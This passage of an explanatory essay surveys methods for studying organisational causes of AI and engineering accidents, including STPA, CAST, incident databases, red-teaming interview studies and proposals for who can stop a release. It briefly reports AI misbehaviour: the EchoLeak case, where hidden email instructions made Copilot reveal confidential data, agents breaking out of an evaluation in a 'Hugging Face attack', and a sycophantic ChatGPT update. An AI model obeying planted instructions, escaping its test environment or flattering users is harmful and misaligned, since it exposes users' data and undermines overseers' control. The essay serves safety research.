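Comparisons inside one organisation avoid some of this difficulty. The Columbia board found that NASA had stopped launches, sometimes for months, to correct faulty wiring and cracks in a support part, even though the schedule and budget were tight then too. The difference was that engineers had already classed those faults as a threat to the mission and foam as a nuisance. This suggests that pressure does most harm when people already believe a problem is minor, which supports Vaughan's account more directly than another disaster would.

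### The vagueness of "culture"

Investigators blamed culture at NASA and Uber, and critics have blamed it at OpenAI. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board defined organisational culture as the values, norms, beliefs and practices that govern how an institution functions. The board considered NASA's culture and structure as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

A definition of culture this broad covers almost everything people do at work. It also invites circular reasoning, in which investigators infer a bad culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain the accident. To avoid this, they have to describe the culture using evidence that does not depend on the outcome.

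Kroll and colleagues, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, also warn that engineers often treat culture as an operating system that a company can install. In their view, culture affects which actions seem legitimate but does not make them happen. A junior pilot who feels free to overrule a captain will prevent an accident only if the airline has already decided to accept the cost of a delay.

This reply makes the idea more useful because it points to facts that an outsider can check. The Columbia board's best evidence about culture consisted of such facts: who could request pictures, how many safety posts one person held, and whether engineers had to prove that a flight was safe or that it was unsafe. Someone could have recorded all of these before the accident. The claim that OpenAI's culture puts growth first would be stronger with similar evidence, such as how often its managers have overruled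 a safety objection and how often they have delayed a release because of one.

### The dispute over future risks from AI

Kroll et al. and Barkett et al. draw on many of the same disasters but disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Kroll et al. "reject questions of risk 'from AI'", which treat AI as a disaster in itself, along with questions about hypothetical inventions such as artificial general intelligence. They argue that risk arises when components interact in real systems, and that speculating about future machines distracts from this. They also accuse the researchers most worried about such machines of relying on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignoring decades of work on safety.

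After the Challenger disaster and the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could work out what had happened and institutions could change. Barkett and colleagues argue that a sufficiently large AI failure might leave nobody able to recover from it or to understand it well enough to learn from it.

Kroll and colleagues are right that a model can do harm only through some larger arrangement of computers, people and rules. The Hugging Face attack depended on missed warnings and switched-off safeguards as well as on the agents' abilities. But this point is compatible with asking questions about future systems. Kroll and colleagues recommend that teams imagine a project has already failed and work out why, which is speculation about an event that has not happened. They also favour a method of Leveson's in which analysts define the losses they want to prevent, then look for every path that leads to them.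 Those losses could include losing control of a future AI system, so the disagreement over such questions is mainly about priorities.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim about distraction on the public in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about AI catastrophes made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not measure how companies and funders divide their money, and distraction there would do the most damage to the kind of research Kroll and colleagues want.

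## How researchers study organisational and social conditions

Researchers study organisations and working conditions by watching people work, questioning them, reading old records, investigating accidents, collecting incident reports and asking people affected by a system to examine it. Each method can reveal things that a test of the machine leaves out, but can also mislead.

An invented hospital can illustrate how researchers study organisational and social conditions. Its emergency department uses a model that recommends a priority for each arriving patient (urgent, soon or can wait) based on their symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. A triage nurse accepts or changes the recommendation. In laboratory tests the model was as accurate as experienced nurses, but patients keep deteriorating in the waiting room and nobody is sure why.

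### Watching people work and asking them about it

An ethnographer would spend weeks or months in the department, including night shifts, taking notes on what people do and talking to them while they do it. Safety specialists distinguish work as managers imagine it from work as people do it, and ethnography is a good way to find the difference. The hospital's procedure might require a nurse to re-examine every waiting patient once an hour. The ethnographer might see that the night nurse has no time for these checks and fills in the forms at the end of her shift. Someone who read only the forms would think the checks had taken place. Google's researchers used this kind of observation in the Thai clinics.

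Observation is slow, so it usually covers only a few places. People may behave better while somebody is watching, though they can rarely keep this up for months. Managers can steer an observer towards their best-run ward. An observer who stays a long time may also start to share the staff's opinion of those managers.

Interviews reach more people than observation does and can uncover their reasons. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied how people build the collections of hostile prompts used in red-teaming. They chose interviews partly because companies and universities keep this work confidential, and partly because watching someone choose a prompt does not show why they chose it. But people forget, and they tend to describe their work as tidier than it was. To limit these problems, the researchers read each participant's published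 papers and datasets beforehand and asked about specific decisions.

Surveys can show how common a problem is, provided enough people answer. Suppose a hospital sends a survey to 200 nurses, 80 reply, and 60 of those (75%) say they are afraid to report mistakes. If none of the other 120 nurses is afraid, the true share is 60 ÷ 200 = 30%. If all of them are, it is 180 ÷ 200 = 90%. Frightened nurses might be more or less likely than others to reply, so the researcher cannot assume that 75% of all the nurses are afraid.

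### Reading records and investigating accidents

In archival reconstruction, the researcher arranges emails, minutes, drafts and test results by date to establish what people knew when they made a decision. Vaughan largely used this method to study the Challenger launch. If a head nurse emailed a request for a second night nurse in March and a patient died in June, the email is better evidence of what she requested than anyone's memory in July.

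Records are incomplete because people settle many things in person or by phone, and organisations may withhold or delete what is written down. Some people also write emails mainly to protect themselves. A researcher who searches an email archive for the word "unsafe" will find the warning that came true, but may overlook dozens of similar warnings about problems that never occurred. Reading a random sample of emails from the same months would show how much the accurate warning stood out at the time.

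Accident investigators combine records with interviews, physical evidence and experiments. Their findings depend partly on their theory of how accidents happen. *Learning lessons from chemical incidents* traces these theories from the "domino" model of 1936 to later ones that include organisations and whole systems. It also notes criticism that one approach, which concentrated on workers' behaviour, tended to blame them. If a nurse left a patient in the queue, for example, an investigator using the domino model might stop at the nurse's action, while one using a systems model would also ask who set the rota.

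Even a good investigation may change little. According to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), regulators in several countries doubt how well organisations learn from incidents and want more rigorous analysis of underlying causes. ESReDA's European guide *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) describes failure to learn as a frequent symptom of deeper problems in an organisation's culture.

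### Incident databases and what they leave out

A database of many incidents can reveal patterns that no single investigation would show. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw on news articles. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that these sources lack the activity logs and technical details investigators need to establish a cause. They cite two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Both could easily fall under the same categories of injury and technical fault in a database, although they call for different repairs.

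Counts can mislead too, because they measure reporting as well as harm. Suppose Ward A files 40 incident reports in a year and Ward B files five, but staff on Ward A report 80% of incidents and staff on Ward B only 5%:

- Ward A: 40 ÷ 0.80 = 50 incidents
- Ward B: 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 incidents

One hospital ward filed fewer incident reports than another but had twice as many incidents. Aviation reduces such underreporting by making it safer to report. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences.

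Ezell and colleagues proposed a way to analyse incidents involving AI agents in August 2025. Investigators would look for three kinds of cause:

- system factors, such as the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page containing malicious instructions
- cognitive errors, meaning visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting (the term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person)

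Ezell and colleagues applied this approach to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell's team could suggest factors of all three kinds, but could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed Microsoft's logs, including the model's written reasoning before it acted.

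Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme with four levels, which run from a pilot's unsafe act up to supervision and the organisation, but their own framework's three categories for AI agents have no equivalent of the upper levels. An investigator who applied these categories to the Hugging Face attack could explain why the agents broke out, but could not classify the on-call staff's decision to let the evaluation continue. To cover that decision, the investigator would also have to collect staff messages, alert records and the rules about who could stop a test.

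### Audits with affected users

Researchers can also recruit people a system affects, ask them to use it or review its decisions, and record what they consider harmful. At the invented hospital, people who speak little English could describe chest pain through an interpreter, and the auditors could compare the priorities they received with those given to fluent speakers who described the same pain.

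Users often notice things that developers can't. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had seen a model's English and Chinese answers to the same question, whether long phone use would affect the user's eyesight. Only someone who reads both languages would have noticed that the English answer was a harsh, sarcastic warning of blindness, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on.

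Volunteers who audit a system may be more confident or angrier than its other users, and each person sees only their own result. A Black patient whom the American cost algorithm passed over could not have discovered the pattern alone. Whoever organises the audit also decides who takes part and what they may examine. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisers collected users' opinions without giving them any power over the decisions.

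### STPA, for finding hazards before an accident

Leveson developed two procedures that include people and organisations in safety analysis. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards in advance and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to explain an accident afterwards. Both procedures treat safety as a control problem, and the controls include a manager's rota and a regulator's rules as well as a computer's commands. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even if no part has broken.

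Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw up a model of who controls whom, and what information comes back to each controller.
3. Identify the control actions that would be unsafe, and the circumstances that would make them so.
4. Work out why somebody might take an unsafe action, or why a safe action might have no effect.

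At the hospital, managers, nurses and patients might agree that the most important loss is a patient's death or lasting injury. The hazard is that a patient who needs urgent treatment waits longer than is safe. "The model recommends the wrong priority" would not qualify as a hazard in STPA, because it describes one component and only one possible cause of the unsafe wait. Analysts who started there could easily overlook the other causes. Reversing the hazard gives the safety requirement that a patient who needs urgent treatment must receive it within the safe time.

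The second step could produce this structure:

| Controller | What it controls | How | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | Updates and settings | Fault reports from the hospital |
| Hospital managers | The nurses' work | The rota and rules about overriding the model | Incident reports and average waiting times |
| Triage nurse | The order of the queue | Giving or removing urgent status | The model's recommendation and the patient's appearance |

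Each controller acts on a belief about the current situation, and poor information can make that belief wrong. Thomas (2024) illustrates this in *STPA Introduction* with a spacecraft whose computer, like the Mars Polar Lander's, wrongly treats the craft as landed. A nurse may be similarly misled by a screen that shows "can wait" because the patient was stable two hours ago.

In the third step, analysts take each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For a nurse giving a patient urgent status, these might be:

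| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The nurse does not give urgent status to a waiting patient who has become critically ill |
| Somebody takes it in the wrong circumstances | She gives it to a stable patient while a critical one needs the only free doctor |
| The timing or order is wrong | She gives it after the safe waiting time has passed |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | She removes it before a doctor has seen the patient |

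The fourth step leads to the staffing and reporting conditions. Take the nurse who does not notice that a waiting patient has become critically ill. She works alone at night. Twelve patients arrive each hour, and she needs four minutes to assess each one and two minutes to re-examine somebody already waiting. The number she can re-examine in an hour is:

(60 − 12 × 4) ÷ 2 = 6

With 20 people waiting, each is rechecked about every three hours and 20 minutes. The model's recommendation may have been correct on arrival, but it is long out of date by the next check.

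The nurses report these cases, but their reports go to the computer department, which closes any report where the software worked as specified. The managers see no incidents and conclude that one nurse is enough. They also demand a written explanation whenever a nurse overrides the model, so a nurse on a temporary contract may decide not to override it. Even when she correctly marks a patient as urgent, doing so may achieve nothing if the only doctor is busy.

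The model makes no mistake in any of these scenarios, so no test of its accuracy would reveal them. The hospital could add a second night nurse, make each recommendation expire after an hour and send incident reports to whoever sets the rota.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. But they promote the method, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents. STPA also considers the worst case and does not estimate probabilities, so a hospital with 60 scenarios and money to deal with five can rank them by the losses they could cause, but not by how likely they are.

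The quality of the result depends on what the analysts know. A team that has never worked a night shift might not think of the re-examinations, so it is a good idea to send an ethnographer first. Thomas (2025) acknowledges in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that beginners may get stuck at the last step, and offers a more formal way to write scenarios and check them for gaps.

### CAST, for explaining an accident afterwards

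CAST starts with something that has already gone wrong. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) sets out five steps:

1. Collect the basic facts about the system, the loss and the events, and list the questions they raise.
2. Model the controls that were supposed to prevent the hazard.
3. Examine what each controller contributed, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed.
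5. Recommend improvements and arrange to check whether they work.

Suppose a man dies at the hospital at 4 a.m. after three hours in the waiting room. A hurried inquiry might find that the nurse failed to re-examine him and recommend more training. An investigator using CAST would ask what she believed about him and what else she was doing, then ask the managers and the computer department the same questions. In the fourth step, the investigator might find that the hospital cut its night nurses from two to one after buying the model, because the seller had promised faster triage, and that nobody had checked whether the hourly re-examinations were still possible.

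Asking why an action seemed reasonable reduces hindsight bias, but the answer depends on what people remember and are willing to admit. CAST also avoids assigning blame, which encourages witnesses to speak but may leave a victim's family without the answer they most want. Some actions still turn out to be unreasonable. An investigator can learn a lot from Uber's staffing decisions and still conclude that the operator should have been watching the road.

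### What machine-learning practitioners thought of these methods

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked whether AI companies could use safety engineering. Between June and August 2022, they interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. In each interview, they spent about five minutes introducing and ten minutes discussing each of two methods, system theoretic process analysis (STPA) and the older failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They varied which method came first.

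FMEA lists the ways each part or step can fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Multiplying the three scores gives a failure scored 9, 2 and 8 the same priority, 144, as one scored 4, 6 and 6, although only the first may be deadly. The likelihood score is also often a guess. One participant described "deep uncertainty", in which nobody can tell whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely. If the deadly failure's likelihood score could be anything from 1 to 9, its priority could range from 72 to 648.

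The participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to their work. Many liked that STPA begins with people and what they stand to lose. But one said it was very difficult to get machine-learning teams to write down a model of an entire system, as STPA's second step requires. Others doubted that either method would work for a general-purpose AI model with no defined use. An ethicist warned that any diagram of a system replaces social life with inadequate stand-ins.

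The interviews are more informative about the companies than about the methods. Participants at four of the six companies said their company had a formal ethics review, but teams used optional reviews unevenly. Ethicists and social scientists often worked outside the product teams and had to persuade engineers to make changes. One participant explained that a product team may agree that a safeguard is a good idea but still reject it because it does not improve the measures managers use to judge the team. Analysts could identify this incentive as a reason for an unsafe decision in the last step of STPA, but the same incentive would make a team reluctant to spend time on STPA.

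These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and nobody in the study applied either method to a real product. The interviews also left too little time for proper feedback on STPA's last step. Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic in an earlier study with eight participants, concluding that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Both studies predate the rapid growth of chatbots, so companies' practices may have changed considerably.

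### How red-teamers decide what counts as harm

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse datasets for red-teaming. Twenty treated the task as searching an enormous number of possible prompts for ones that make a model misbehave. The other two treated it as detecting contradictory or offensive content. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts and replies, although a model that refuses a dangerous request at first may comply after several turns of conversation.

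Ten participants reused existing datasets and so adopted the original creators' definition of harm. They still had to choose what to use from those datasets, and one concentrated on illegal acts because they seemed more serious than false news about celebrities. People who created their own datasets also relied on personal judgement. One participant building a set of questions about stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A researcher working abroad was unsure whether a prompt about smoking cannabis was harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. Later researchers who reuse such a dataset may mistake one person's judgement for an established standard.

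None of the 22 people in the study had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. But all had a background in computer science and 15 were doctoral students, so the study describes academic red-teaming better than red-teaming at large companies. OpenAI, for example, consulted outside experts before it released GPT-4.

The researchers' training also matters. All four had studied human–computer interaction, which examines how people use technology, and they recommend a larger role for researchers from that field. They may well be right, but security engineers reading the same transcripts might have recommended something else.

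### Checking the findings

Researchers usually analyse interviews by coding them, or labelling each passage by theme. If a second person codes the same transcript, the two can see where they disagree. Alvarado Garcia and Wan both attended every interview. They coded the first few separately, merged their lists of themes and then divided the rest between them, discussing any doubtful cases, so one person did the initial coding of most transcripts. Rismani and colleagues write that two researchers coded every interview. But they also write that the lead author coded all 30 and three colleagues coded 15 between them, which seems to leave half with only one coder.

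Agreement between coders can look better than it is. Suppose two people read 100 passages and each labels ten as "afraid to report". They agree on 90 of the 100, but two people who assigned the label at random, at the same rate, would agree on about 82:

(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82

A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

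(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. In this example, the coders agreed on only five passages where the label applied, and each applied it to five others that the other coder did not. Both AI studies instead settled disagreements by discussion, which can resolve misunderstandings but cannot expose an assumption that everyone shares.

Several sources are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If three nurses say that the night shift is understaffed, they may all be repeating what they heard at the same meeting. The rota, the times recorded on patients' charts and an ethnographer's notes would support the claim much more strongly, because a rumour could not easily have affected all of them.

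To learn whether understaffing causes the harm, researchers also need places where nothing went wrong. Suppose a hospital adds a second night nurse and its rate of missed emergencies falls from 12 to 6 per 1,000 patients. At a similar hospital that changes nothing, the rate falls from 11 to 10. The best estimate of the nurse's effect is a reduction of five, not six:

(12 − 6) − (11 − 10) = 5

This assumes that the two hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend. It would be wrong if, for example, the hospital with the extra nurse had also moved to a new building that year.

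### Who is allowed to look

A researcher can usually enter a workplace only with the organisation's permission, and an organisation with something to hide is less likely to give it. Secrecy agreements also prevent many employees and contractors from talking. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people in industry to an interview, and three agreed (19%), compared with 19 of the 60 people they invited from outside industry (32%). The numbers are small, but they fit the researchers' description of a closed industry. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, some participants could not disclose everything because of confidentiality.

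Companies can also restrict outside researchers' access to the tools they need. One participant told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned his laboratory from using its models because the laboratory's red-teaming produced harmful content. OpenAI had a reason to ban users who produce such content, since some could be criminals. But a company that can exclude outside researchers has considerable influence over what they find.

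Many researchers gain access by working for the companies they study. Four of the seven people who wrote the paper on safety engineering list Google as an affiliation, and Wan carried out the red-teaming study during an internship at IBM. Employees know whom to ask and can see systems that outsiders cannot, but their employer has power over their careers and sometimes over what they publish. In 2020, Google asked the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left during the dispute, and she said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

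The research community is also small. Joshua Kroll and Andrew Smart helped write both the 2022 interview study and *Unsafe at any AUC*, so the two publications are not independent evidence for applying system safety to AI.

Official inquiries can compel people to cooperate. The congressional committee that investigated the 737 MAX obtained emails and minutes that Boeing would have been very unlikely to give to university researchers. Lawsuits can also make documents public, and Leveson and Turner relied on such documents for their account of the Therac-25. Ezell and colleagues argue that regulators could also require AI developers to hand over the information needed to find the cause of an incident, and could set standards for the analysis. They add that regulators may lack the technical expertise to use this information.

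Investigators can subpoena only records that still exist. In 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's replies for 30 days by default, though it kept them longer when it detected misuse. If nobody suspected a problem for two months, the most useful evidence might already have been deleted. Legal proceedings also make witnesses cautious. US law limits this problem in transport accidents by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from civil suits for damages.

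Most inquiries begin after somebody has been hurt, so they rarely examine organisations that had a near miss or no accident. Academics can study those organisations during ordinary working days, but only if the organisations give them access.

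## Proposals for computer and social scientists to test together

Even when a company gives researchers access, it may not act on their results. Since 2019, several groups have proposed that computer scientists and social scientists test AI systems together. The proposals differ in whom they would involve and when, but most would leave release decisions with the managers who already make them. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the ChatGPT update and the Hugging Face attack, people inside the companies involved had seen signs of the problem, so adding experts without giving them more authority might have changed little.

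### Experiments on human judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, is an early and often misread example. In a post announcing the paper, they wrote that OpenAI was starting the research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

The paper deals with one way of aligning AI with human values, in which developers ask people many questions about which answers or actions are better, then train a system on the replies. The result depends on how well people answer, and people have biases, gaps in their knowledge and limited patience for complicated reasoning. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI agents argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. If the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for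 Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow both points even if they would not have thought of them.

The hope behind debate was that the most convincing argument would usually be the true one. But a prejudiced judge might reward whichever agent exploited the prejudice, so debate could make good judges better and bad ones worse. AI systems in 2019 could not argue well enough to settle the question, so the paper proposed experiments in which people played both the agents and the judge. It called for psychologists, economists and other social scientists to design these experiments before the technology was ready.

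Such experiments could help explain why users rewarded a flattering chatbot, but not why managers released it, because the research is about human judges rather than the company. The paper's title is much broader than its proposal, which gives social scientists a role in the laboratory but none in release decisions.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose testing more than the model. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, divide evaluation into three layers:

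- capability, meaning what a system produces and what its training data and filters contain
- human interaction, meaning what happens to the people who use the system or see its output
- systemic impact, meaning effects on institutions, the economy and the environment

They use misinformation as an example. A capability test can count a system's false statements. An experiment with readers can show how many of those statements people believe, which may depend on whether the product labels AI-generated content. Research on systemic impact would examine trust in the news and whether a country has institutions that check facts.

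A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second layer matters. Chatbot A gives false answers 2% of the time but sounds certain, and its users believe 70% of them. Chatbot B gives false answers 4% of the time but expresses doubt when it should, and its users believe only 25%. The share of all answers that mislead someone is:

- A: 0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4%
- B: 0.04 × 0.25 = 1.0%

B looks worse on a capability test but misleads fewer people. An evaluator would also have to check whether B's users had started to doubt its true answers.

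Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for capability tests to the company that develops the model. The company that builds a product on the model is best placed to study the product's users, and governments and other outside organisations are often best placed to study systemic effects. The same company often develops the model and builds the product. The work can happen in a different order, because researchers can study a similar technology, make forecasts or run a pilot before a full release.

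Their survey of existing tests ended on 10 October 2023 and found few that covered human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters of the tests examined only text. Of 83 tests for stereotyping and similar harms, 17% concerned gender and occupation, while age, religion, disability and social class received little attention. The survey is three years old and includes only tests its compilers knew about, so it is a poor guide to practice in 2026.

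Dividing the work of evaluation does not solve the problem of timing. A developer can finish a capability test in days, but effects on public trust may take years to appear. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluations to have real consequences, but making a government responsible for studying systemic effects does not give it the power to hold back a product in the meantime.

### From a concept to a score

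A company can involve every kind of expert and still measure the wrong thing. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI resembles the measurement problems of the social sciences, where researchers try to put numbers on ideas such as poverty or trust. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024), names four levels between an idea and a result, and observes that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad idea to a test without writing down exactly what they mean by the idea.

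Weidinger and colleagues describe Winogender, a set of sentences for testing whether software can work out who a pronoun refers to. Developers later used it to measure "bias" in general-purpose models. Its narrow focus on gender and occupation then influenced tests of image generators, although nobody had shown that this was the most important kind of bias in images.

Here is how the four levels might apply to sycophancy, the fault in the April 2025 ChatGPT update. The example and the choice of participants are invented:

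| Level | Example | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by sycophancy, including excessive praise, agreement with mistakes and encouragement of bad plans | Users, their families, clinicians and engineers |
| Systematised concept | A chatbot is sycophantic if it rates a plan more highly when the user claims it than when the user attributes it to a friend | Psychologists, clinicians and engineers |
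| Measurement instrument | 200 plans, each in two versions, with instructions for rating the chatbot's approval from 1 to 5 | Engineers and specialists in surveys |
| Instance-level measurements | The two ratings for each plan | Trained raters and statisticians |

Suppose a user wants to stop taking medication. The chatbot's approval is rated 4 when the plan is the user's own and 2 when it is a friend's, a difference of 2. If 50 of the 200 plans produce that difference and the other 150 produce none, the average is:

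(50 × 2 + 150 × 0) ÷ 200 = 0.5

If the 50 plans are the dangerous ones, even half a point on a five-point scale matters, because the chatbot is flattering people when flattery can hurt them. A clinician would want a separate score for those plans.

The definition would also give a score of zero to a chatbot that praised every plan extravagantly, whoever had thought of it. Adding another thousand plans to the test would not help, because the mistake is in the definition. A psychiatrist who cannot program could notice this if somebody showed her the written definition.

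The main attraction of the approach is that it is meant to open the debate about concepts to people with different backgrounds and let everyone see whether a dispute is about the concept or how it is measured. Wallach and colleagues want both. The extra step takes time, and people may never agree on one definition, in which case a company would need several scores. Somebody would still have to decide how high a score is too high for a model to be released. OpenAI had trouble with that decision as well as with the missing test.

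### Red-teaming before there is a model

Several proposals would use red-teaming to examine organisations. For a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that these events let the public judge only systems that companies had already built. They want a wider public discussion of how much safety people can reasonably expect. They also want people who live with AI to help shape systems during development, though this would not give the public a vote on whether to release them.

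Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, offer a more detailed plan. A team of engineers, policy specialists, ethicists and experts in the relevant field would question a project at seven stages, starting before anyone has written code. This table shortens their questions. The cases in the last column are not theirs, and matching them to questions is much easier in hindsight.

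| Stage | A question for the team | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Is AI needed, and what must it never do? | The US health-cost algorithm |
| Design | Might people rely on it too much? | Uber's test cars |
| Data | What do the training data leave out? | Eye screening in dim Thai clinics |
| Development | How secure are the tools and surroundings in which engineers build it? | OpenAI's test environment |
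| Deployment | What happens if a service it depends on fails? | Thai clinics with slow connections |
| Maintenance | Do staff get so many false alarms that they ignore real ones? | The Therac-25 |
| Retirement | What could go wrong when users move to a replacement? | None of the cases here |

At the first stage, for example, a doctor on the team might have asked whether a health system could accept a programme that passed over sick people with low bills. The developers could then have changed what the software predicted at almost no cost. After hospitals had bought the software, the same change required new software and new contracts.

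Majumdar and colleagues also recommend a shared system for reporting faults. Reports would carry labels so that Meta, for instance, could automatically receive any about its Llama 3.3 model. Testers who acted in good faith would be protected from legal or other penalties. A similar system could have helped hospitals that used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine.

Majumdar and colleagues propose that organisations track each problem a red team finds, correct the important ones and check the corrections, but add that organisations need not address every risk. This is realistic, because a good red team will find more than a company can fix. It also means that managers under pressure to release decide which risks count. Majumdar and colleagues concede that coordinating so many people would be hard and that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI. They report no trial of the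 full plan. Two of them belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, so their agreement with Singh and colleagues is not independent support.

Gillespie and colleagues would put the researchers outside the companies. They call for a coordinated network of scholars to study red-teaming as a technique, as a form of labour and as a public health concern. They argue that many good scholars studied content moderation, but a network might have had more influence on how companies organised it. It is difficult to know whether it would have. Facebook's headquarters received a clear warning about Myanmar in 2015, and one more academic report might not have persuaded it to hire enough Burmese readers. A network would probably be more useful for comparing companies. Each AI company red-teams in its own way, and somebody who had studied five of them could spot an omission that the staff of each considered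 normal.

### What trials have shown

Some parts of these proposals have had a trial. *STAR* (2024) tested a more systematic way of red-teaming language models. Its designers generated instructions from a set of variables instead of leaving testers to choose their own attacks. With invented numbers, five rules that a model should not break, six groups of people it might insult and four types of conversation would give:

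5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations

A team with time for 240 conversations could try each combination twice. If the testers chose what to try, they might spend most of their time on a few obvious insults.

The designers also matched testers to tasks by expertise and demographic group, and added an arbitration step that used the testers' reasoning. They report that the method produced better evidence and let them target particular risks at no extra cost. These results fit the Korean study of red-teaming by people who face a stereotype, and support recruiting testers for what they know. They do not show that the public was harmed less, which would depend on what developers did with the evidence.

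The 2023 event at the DEF CON hacking conference tested how many people could take part. Its organisers removed technical barriers so that novices, and even children, could attack the chatbots alongside security consultants and doctoral students. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that such an event can include a wider range of people than most company teams. But the organisers had to negotiate access with the companies, and any improvement to the chatbots depended on the companies' goodwill. Volunteer events also take a lot of work to arrange and have no obvious way to grow. Singh and colleagues value them partly as public education, which is worthwhile but is a different aim from making a product safe.

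Attendance and the number of faults found are weak measures of success. Suppose one team finds 200 serious faults and the company corrects 20 of them, while another team finds 80 and the company corrects 60. A useful trial would follow each fault until somebody had corrected it and checked the result, but companies rarely publish enough information for outsiders to do this.

Appointed critics have a long history. According to one history that Gillespie and colleagues cite, the Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. Majumdar and colleagues describe a military version, a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the 1973 war to challenge the prevailing view. Before the war, Israeli analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat.

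Psychologists have tested the idea by telling one member of a group to disagree. Kroll and colleagues, citing 2001 work by Charlan Nemeth and others, report that this has limited effects if the critic does not really hold the opinion or the others see the criticism as a formality. Experimental groups have no product to launch and no careers to protect, so the effect may differ in size in a company. The finding is still a reason to choose critics who have real doubts over people who take turns objecting. Kroll and colleagues also cite a study in which a sociologist was especially valuable as a critic, although its lead author has published with Kroll.

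Companies' attempts to involve the public have been less encouraging. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the US AI industry, which found that companies mainly looked for commercially useful concerns and usually started late in development. They rarely included people who are affected by a system but do not use it, such as patients ranked by a hospital's software. Kroll and colleagues contrast this with ORES, a machine-learning project at Wikipedia. Volunteers could raise problems, examine early versions, adjust settings and relabel the training data, and they corrected many biases and errors this way. One of Kroll's co-authors helped to write the account of ORES. Wikipedia's volunteers also already ran much of the site, which gave them control that a company's customers seldom have.

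The Thai eye-screening study may be the best example of joint work that changed a system in use. It had no comparison group, but Google's researchers could act on what they saw, unlike most participants in the other trials.

### Who can stop a release

The two 2026 papers on accidents focus more on power. Kroll and colleagues write that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Without these, the critic may only make a project look well examined. The engineers at Morton Thiokol had the knowledge and the opportunity to object to the Challenger launch, but their managers could withdraw the objection without them.

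Barkett and colleagues propose giving safety staff their own chain of command, separate from the managers responsible for release dates. The staff could delay or stop a release, and managers under pressure to ship could not overrule them. Anyone could raise a safety objection in writing and get a written answer, and the objection would also go to someone outside the product's management. A system would reach more users in stages, and each new stage would require evidence that the system was safe. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers who objected were expected to prove that launching was unsafe, and they were overruled.

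| Proposal | Who would do the work | When | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and Askell | Social scientists who experiment on human judges | Before AI can do the task | None |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Developers, product companies, governments and other outsiders | Before and after release | No veto comes with the roles |
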